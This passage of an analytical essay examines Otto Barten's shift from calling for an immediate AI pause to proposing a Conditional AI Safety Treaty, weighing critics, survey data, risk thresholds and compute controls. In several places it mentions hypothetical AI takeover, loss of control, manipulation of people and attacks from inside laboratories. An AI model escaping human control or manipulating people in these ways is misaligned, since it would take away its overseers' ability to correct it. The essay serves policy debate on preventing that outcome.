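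One commenter disputed the claim about defence. They argued that an AI aligned well enough to do research and run factories could use unclaimed resources in space to build an enormous industrial base, and that any later hostile AI would be hopelessly outmatched. On this view, people need a lasting ban only if alignment fails. Barten replied that an aligned AI would have to wait for human permission, and that most people would want to restrict something so powerful and alien. He also thought an AI might be able to take over the world before it could industrialise space. The commenter answered that rivalry between states would push them to expand anyway, unless they could reach and verify a deal not to.

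Barten's strongest point is that alignment research alone does nothing about people who ignore it. But he moved too quickly from "almost everyone" to "everyone". The leading laboratories, and probably their governments, would support a rule that exempts the laboratories, but a rule that binds them would have to overcome their opposition. The July article also makes developing the riskiest systems conditional on decisively solving alignment. So even under Barten's own plan, regulation keeps people safe in the meantime, and whether the restrictions on those systems can ever be lifted depends largely on solving alignment.

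### Testing models or pausing first

Many people who found a pause too radical preferred evaluations (evals), which test whether a trained model has dangerous capabilities. In a forum comment written after the TIME article, Otto argued that the two approaches were more alike than they seemed, because if an eval shows that a model is dangerous, somebody has to stop development, which is a pause. He called the choice between them "mostly a choice about timing".

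He thought that waiting for a failed test was bad timing. He compared relying on evals to walking to the edge of an abyss and planning to stop at the last moment, but "we're in thick mist and we can't see the abyss". He argued that nobody knows what to test for, because nobody knows which capabilities will prove fatal, and that a catastrophe could happen before anyone runs the test.

If the test did work and the result was alarming, thousands of people at the leading laboratories would have to stop work, and someone would have to keep the existing models from leaking. Governments would have to pass laws and sign agreements, and the public would have to support them. Barten called pausing "a social process" of unknown length and concluded that "the sooner we start, the higher our chance of survival".

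He is right that a test is of little use if nobody has arranged what happens when a model fails it. But most of the slow work he listed, such as drafting the law and negotiating the treaty, can begin while training continues. His argument supports starting the preparations early, and he later built his treaty proposal around a trigger of this kind.

In the same comment, he also wrote that "we don't know how to implement a pause beyond a few years duration". Better hardware and algorithms might put frontier models within reach of far more people. Barten believed that peaceful international regulation could solve this, but he expected it to be hard and said that the necessary plans did not exist. If governments can hold a pause for only a few years, they may do better to wait until AI is close to dangerous than to pause immediately, with models at the level of GPT-4. Pausing early makes sense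 mainly if the first years produce the controls needed to keep the pause going.

### Starting a pause and ending it

Barten and Meindertsma expected readers to call their plan unrealistic, perhaps because society would not stop progress over a speculative scenario, market forces were too strong, or rival countries would never coordinate. They replied that people had barely begun to take in the danger. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had started to warn of extinction because they saw AI becoming more capable. They expected more leading figures to join them as AI improved further, and wrote that measures that looked impossible might "rapidly gain support". They ended the article by predicting a pause "sooner than we think".

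More than three years later, no government had imposed a pause. Support for the idea did grow, at least as measured by signatures. The FLI letter has about 32,000, while more than 134,000 people have signed FLI's September 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

Growing alarm does less to solve the problem of rival countries. In comments on the letter on LessWrong, readers asked how anyone would enforce a pause on foreign governments that outsiders could not stop from building nuclear weapons. Others worried that OpenAI, then clearly ahead and at least openly concerned about safety, would lose its lead to less careful developers. The Future of Life Institute had answered such worries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Barten could not use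 that answer, because his pause was open-ended. Until China joined the treaty, an American and British cap would hold back the leaders while everyone else reached GPT-4's level and then passed it. One LessWrong reader pointed out that an *enforced* pause avoids this problem, but that makes the proposal depend heavily on the treaty coming quickly.

Other critics feared that a pause could become permanent. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, for example, turned into a phase-out. Barten's conditions make this likely, since no society has ever fully reconciled its members' values or foreseen all the effects of a new technology. A long pause would also delay the benefits of safe AGI, which Barten agreed might cure diseases and create great wealth.

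A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* thought that preventing AGI might require giving up political freedom. The commenter argued that a regime able to prevent AGI reliably and permanently would need to be more stable than any state in history and have surveillance powers that its leaders could turn on dissidents. Barten replied that he did not oppose AGI as such and would welcome it if companies could prove it safe. He said much the same regulation would be necessary even with aligned AI, to keep reckless people from running their own. He expected that "we'll keep our democracies", and that some companies and researchers would be unable to do certain things, as already happens in other industries. The commenter was not reassured and asked what kind of institution could stop unaligned AI indefinitely but would be useless for repression.

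Hardware controls are the closest thing to such an institution in Barten's plan. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is little threat to anyone's freedom. But if the cap eventually falls to what an ordinary computer can do, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers, and the commenter's fear would be much more reasonable. Barten's confidence is justified for the early years of a pause, the only years for which he thought anyone knew how to run one.

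### What the public knows

Barten's answer to the charge of being unrealistic depends on awareness, so his own organisation's surveys partly test it. Since December 2022 the Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware if they list AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but "technology" does not count. The question does not mention AI, so it measures how many people connect AI with extinction unprompted.

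The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results up to December 2025, and its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* adds a survey from 2026.

| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory says its sample was 300 adults living in the United States and fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points for the last two results and about four for the two before them. The change from 12% to 15% could therefore be chance. The later increases are too large to be chance, although people who take online surveys may hear more about AI than other Americans do. The Observatory calls the method rough.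 Some participants did not take every question seriously, and it does not consider the 24% or the 34% very meaningful alone.

Readers on LessWrong objected that a person could know about the danger and still rank three others above it. They added that two people could both put AI in their top three while one thought extinction likely and the other nearly impossible. The Existential Risk Observatory accepted both points but doubted they mattered much, because few people have three other serious extinction worries. It had also tried asking for probabilities, but some participants gave high numbers without seeing any danger from AI. Both methods usually showed similar trends.

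The surveys are good evidence that awareness has risen, which is the part of Barten's forecast that has come true. They are weaker evidence on whether a pause is closer. Only a third of the sample named AI on a list of three, which requires much less than the sincere belief that Barten, in 2022, had wanted from about half the public. The Observatory reports that people who are aware often support strong measures, including a government-mandated pause. Yet in December 2025 it still considered a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction unlikely. After the 2026 survey, it wrote that higher awareness seemed to make meaningful regulation significantly more likely.

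### Barten's role in PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, Barten's co-author in TIME, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has national chapters on several continents. It wants to pause frontier AI until people can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control, which is close to what he and Barten asked for in July 2023.

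Barten's formal position at PauseAI came after the article, since the Dutch foundation behind the group dates from 13 February 2024, seven months later. PauseAI lists him as secretary of its three-member board, with Meindertsma as chairman. The board positions are unpaid. The listing gives no appointment date for Barten, but a version of PauseAI's legal page from before the end of 2025 already lists him as secretary.

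Despite his board seat, Barten did not defend an immediate pause in everything he wrote. In *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* (November 2024), he observed that many people found PauseAI's proposed global pause politically unpalatable because AGI might still be a long way off.

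## From an immediate pause to a conditional treaty

In July 2023 Barten wanted governments to immediately halt training above the level of GPT-4. In May 2024 he made the halt conditional, writing in TIME that a pause would be necessary if AI kept improving and nobody had a satisfactory plan for alignment. When AI came close to being able to take over, he wrote, governments would have to force the laboratories to stop, and doing otherwise "would be suicidal". He did not repeat the call for a cap at GPT-4. In the meantime, he listed measures he thought states could agree on fairly easily, such as licences for developers, evals, tracking of AI hardware and more liability for laboratories. A developer with a licence could keep training larger models.

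Barten still had a reputation for wanting a ban. *Ban Advanced Future AI Before It Is Too Late?* (Fleming, 2024), an October interview, introduced him as the founder of a think tank dedicated to stopping advanced AI from ever emerging. Barten himself proposed only that the leading AI nations pause large training runs if and when AI came too close to loss of control, and he already called this a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The word "ban" had some basis, though, because he also said he was unsure whether people would *ever* be able to build AI beyond that point responsibly.

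### How the treaty would work

Barten presented the treaty to a wider public in TIME on 15 November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders "once we get too close to loss of control". He uses "loss of control" to mean that an AI has become so capable that people can no longer stop it from achieving its goals.

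Barten took the conditional form from "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal *Science* earlier that year. Under such a commitment, a developer or government promises what it will do if tests find a particular dangerous capability. Several laboratories had already made such promises about their own models, but Barten wanted states to make binding ones.

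AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments had set up to test models, would decide when AI was too close. Barten chose them because they knew how to run evals and did not belong to the laboratories. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, he explained why he would not let developers judge their own work. As an engineer, he had found that solving the problem at hand takes up nearly all your attention, and AI developers also own shares in the result. He thought academics were only somewhat better, since they want to publish first.

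The treaty would not restrict existing AI or future AI built for a single task, such as modelling the climate or finding medicines. Laboratories could build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below, "say, 0.002% per year".

Barten argued that this design should appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks AI will never get out of control should expect the condition never to apply, so they have no reason to refuse. If they turn out to be wrong, the agreement will already be in place.

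### A risk of 0.002% a year

Barten described 0.002% a year as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors, which adds up to about 0.2% over a century. Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century, which Barten considers realistic, comes to about 0.1% a year, or about fifty times the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) includes expert forecasts that put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 2% by 2050. That is roughly 0.08% a year, or forty times the threshold, though the forecast may cover catastrophes other than loss of control.

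Barten has given different figures for acceptable reactor risk. A month before the TIME article, he told Fleming that regulators require a meltdown risk below 0.0001%, or one in a million, a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which works out the treaty in more detail, cites an American goal of keeping the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

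| Figure | Risk per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor limit in Fleming | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| AI limit in TIME | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Reactor goal in Scholefield and colleagues | 0.01% | 1% |
| Ord's estimate for AI | about 0.1% | 10% |

Barten wrote "say", so he was giving an example, not a rule. But a treaty would need one number, and the highest reactor figure is a hundred times the lowest.

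The comparison with reactors also understates the risk from AI. Regulators can set a limit for each reactor because humanity survives meltdowns, but it might not survive losing control of an AI even once. If the world's roughly 400 reactors each had a 0.002% annual risk of meltdown, one would melt down about every 125 years. If fifty AI models were each at the same limit, and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 0.1% a year, which matches Ord's estimate. A limit on the combined risk from all models would fit Barten's purpose better.

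A laboratory would probably struggle to demonstrate such a low risk. If it relied only on a clean record, it would need about 150,000 years of trouble-free operation to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Nuclear engineers avoid this wait by calculating the risk from the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI. Barten told Fleming that he was no expert in how companies should demonstrate the risk and expected it to be very difficult. Until somebody finds a method, the treaty would in effect ban general AI near the danger point.

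### Thresholds, audits and inspections

The TIME article does not explain how anyone would notice a dangerous training run. Scholefield and colleagues start with a compute threshold above which every model would be supervised, and they leave the safety institutes to set the number. The proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ operations, suggested by the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to PauseAI's 10²⁵. GPT-4 took an estimated 2×10²⁵ operations to train, so any threshold in that range would put models trained with as much compute as GPT-4 under supervision from the first day.

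Institutes or other public bodies would then test each such model periodically during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and its handling of risk. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much those customers used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause that model. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply all these rules to military models too. They make no exception for an international laboratory, though several of the proposals they reviewed do.

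This proposal is more workable than the version in TIME, but it weakens the argument that sceptics have nothing to lose. A government that expects no loss of control would still have to open its largest models to auditors and its data centres to inspectors as soon as the treaty took effect. The proposal also widens the grounds for a pause to include deliberate misuse, such as help with making weapons, and other malfunctions.

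The draft is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the next sentence, however, states must pause a model if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. The institutes may be unable to establish either for a powerful new model. This could be the usual case, since Scholefield and colleagues concede that evals are an immature science and cannot certify that a model is safe. The treaty would then be much stricter if it paused models by default than if it permitted them.

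States could catch cheating by tracking chips through customs and financial records, searching for data centres by satellite and electricity use, inspecting sites, and perhaps building chips that report their location. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible of these methods and such chips the least. In the podcast interview, Barten said he would regulate the supply chain and not individual programmers, since advanced chips depend on a few factories and on suppliers such as a single German maker of mirrors. He was sceptical of universal surveillance, and doubted that regulation would still be possible once anyone could build dangerous AI on their own computer. So the treaty, like the 2023 cap, works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware.

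### Getting Washington and Beijing to sign

In November 2024 Barten suggested that a Trump government might be just what was needed for a treaty with China, as several people close to Trump had spoken of AI's dangers. A commenter objected that the Trump camp's interest in AGI came largely from wanting to build it before China did. Barten did not disagree, but answered that recognising how powerful AGI could be is often a first step towards worrying about it. He admitted that this recognition might also increase the risk.

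Barten made the case for a treaty to the American and Chinese governments in the South China Morning Post in May 2025, after they had agreed to cut tariffs. He argued that each might want to regulate AI but fear giving the other an advantage, and that a treaty would remove this fear by binding both. He also warned that, even if people keep control of AGI, either country might sabotage the other's project to avoid being dominated, which could escalate into war. A treaty, he argued, would also let China accept controls on computing power on equal terms, in place of the export restrictions that the United States had imposed alone.

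That is a real incentive for China. It is less clear what the United States would gain by giving up a lead. A reader made a similar point under *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), Barten's announcement of the paper, comparing AI with climate talks, where large polluters resist costs that they think fall mainly on them. The reader also noted that the United States had recently become less willing to bind itself. Barten thanked the reader for an "interesting approach". By May he too said that the international political climate was quite hostile to cooperation.

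The institutes are another difficulty. Barten's TIME article lists China among the countries that had set one up, but according to Scholefield and colleagues, it had no official national institute, only five organisations that did similar work. In his newspaper article, he noted that the international network of institutes left China out, and said China must join. Even if it did, an institute might get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so China would have to trust an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa. The institutes belong to the governments that are racing, though they may be independent of the laboratories. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. That would help, but judging what a model can do is much harder than finding the data centre that houses it.

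### Why he moved the trigger

Barten's treaty relies on evals, although in 2023 he argued that relying on them was like walking towards an abyss in thick mist. A commenter asked him whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop. He does not appear to have explained publicly why his earlier argument no longer holds.

Political tactics explain part of the change. Barten knew that many people found an immediate global pause unpalatable, and he later said the main advantage of the condition was that sceptics could sign. But in the podcast interview he also described his own preference, imagining that he could impose a pause without having to persuade anyone. He said he would still find it hard to do so now, because AI was probably not at that level yet and there was a big economic reason to continue.

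In the article that proposed the treaty, Barten also wrote that AGI might be only a few years away, but his judgement of existing models had changed. In July 2023 he thought AI might already be getting close to human level. Sixteen months later, after stronger models had appeared, he considered all current AI far below the danger point. The absence of a disaster is a fair reason to relax about models like GPT-4, but it is much weaker evidence about their successors.

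His principle has hardly changed since 2020, when he wanted to postpone AGI until the risk fell below some threshold. In May 2024 he wrote that AI which could become uncontrollable "must not be created in the first place", and the treaty would forbid creating it.

In *We should think about the pivotal act again* (August 2025), Barten applied this principle even to a future in which the treaty has failed. He considered an AI that needs little computing power and quickly becomes a superintelligence. He objected to Yudkowsky's idea of disabling the world's AI chips, because people would build new ones unless the aligned superintelligence suppressed them forever. He wanted the superintelligence instead to demonstrate its power without harming anyone, explain the danger, and switch itself off, so that people could choose regulation freely. In 2023 he had treated the pivotal act as an alternative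 to regulation, but now he treated it as a way to win support for regulation. The plan is fragile because, after the first AI switches itself off, people might have very little time to agree on rules before somebody builds another.

The most convincing explanation is therefore that Barten kept his principle, became less worried about the models of the day, and found that a conditional treaty suited both his new view and the politics. The change is coherent, but signing a treaty in advance answers only half of his 2023 argument. It addresses his point that laws and international agreements take too long to arrange after a failed test, but not his point that nobody knows what to test for.

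### Who decides how close is too close

When Barten posted the TIME article on the EA Forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), a commenter called its original headline clickbait. The headline promised a solution, but the commenter objected that the article left safety institutes to work out the crucial details later. Barten changed the title and replied that he wanted to outline "the contours" of a solution. He said others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause".

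Legislators often leave technical limits to experts, but usually when the experts already have a way of finding the answer, as with the strength of a bridge. Here the limit is most of the treaty's substance. Two governments could sign the same text, one expecting it to apply within a year and the other expecting it never to apply, and Barten's argument about sceptics depends on this. Their disagreement would return when an institute first recommended a pause, with far more money at stake.

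He had given Fleming a fuller answer than the one on the forum. He wanted a large safety margin, with the "red lines" at its beginning, because nobody is likely to know exactly where control would be lost. He listed capabilities that probably matter, including manipulation, long-term planning, hacking, weapons manufacturing, self-improvement and an AI's understanding of its own situation, and thought that certain combinations could be existentially dangerous. In his view, AI was already good at manipulating people but not yet at long-term planning. A margin is a sensible response to uncertainty, but regulators need a rough idea of where the danger begins to decide how large to make it. Barten acknowledged that researchers had done surprisingly little to connect capability levels with ways of losing control.

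Barten wants the treaty in place early because a sudden breakthrough might bring AGI within months. Yet when the podcast's hosts asked whether states would sign without a catastrophe first, he put his hope in gradual progress, which would make AI visibly more dangerous and so change people's minds. These positions are in tension. Gradual progress would give governments time to act even without a treaty in advance, so they need one most if progress is sudden, when they would have had the least reason to sign.

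### Stopping now or stopping late

PauseAI, on whose board Barten sits, continued to call for an immediate pause. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks individual countries, above all the United States, to pause training above GPT-4 "right now". It then asks for a global pause, on the grounds that no country will hold back for long while others continue. Its founder, Meindertsma, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the present path is too dangerous and that a pause would give people time to think. One great advantage of this position over Barten's is that nobody has to identify the point at which AI becomes too dangerous. Barten considers it a defensible view, and said in May 2025 that he supported PauseAI's work.

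The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known, argues for nearly the opposite timing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everybody, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

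(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's fuller model, safety improves fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. Progress later slows, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. If the risk starts very high and falls slowly, the best delay is much longer, and in extreme cases the best choice in the model is never to launch.

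This is a reason to save a pause for late in development, and Barten does not give one himself. But it does not support his treaty, because Bostrom would pause after a laboratory has the dangerous system, while Barten would pause before then. If an AI could attack from inside the laboratory, as Barten and Martin feared in July 2025, Bostrom's researchers would be studying it too late.

Barten and Bostrom also differ in whose interests they count. Bostrom considers only people already alive, and notes that he earlier found very long delays can be best if future generations count too. Barten says extinction would be a tragedy for "our complete history and our complete future". Someone who shares that view can accept Bostrom's calculations without accepting his conclusion about timing.

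The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed something closer to Barten's trigger. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that a panel of experts confirm when AI has crossed a technical threshold. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. A one-month pause is far easier to promise than an open-ended one. But MacAskill would begin negotiations only after the panel's confirmation, while Barten wants the agreement finished by then.

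### The trigger in late 2026

In November 2024, Barten assumed that all current AI was "far below loss of control level". A month earlier he had told Fleming that, according to Hinton and Bengio, people might lose control of AI in five to twenty years, which meant 2029 at the earliest. He also wanted a large safety margin, so the institutes would have to call a halt some time before then. If control could be lost in 2029, the trigger for a halt could be near by late 2026, even if his assumption was correct when he made it.

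Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Pachocki also thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. That argument would count against a pause just when Barten's treaty required one.

Barten does not appear to have said publicly in 2026 whether he thinks the trigger is near. The latest entry in a list of his forum posts as Otto is the launch of TakeOverBench in January.

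The institutes he wanted to make this judgement have since changed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it has kept testing frontier models. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies on voluntary testing. Both kept technical staff who could help make the judgement, but neither reorganisation gave either institute the power to halt a training run.
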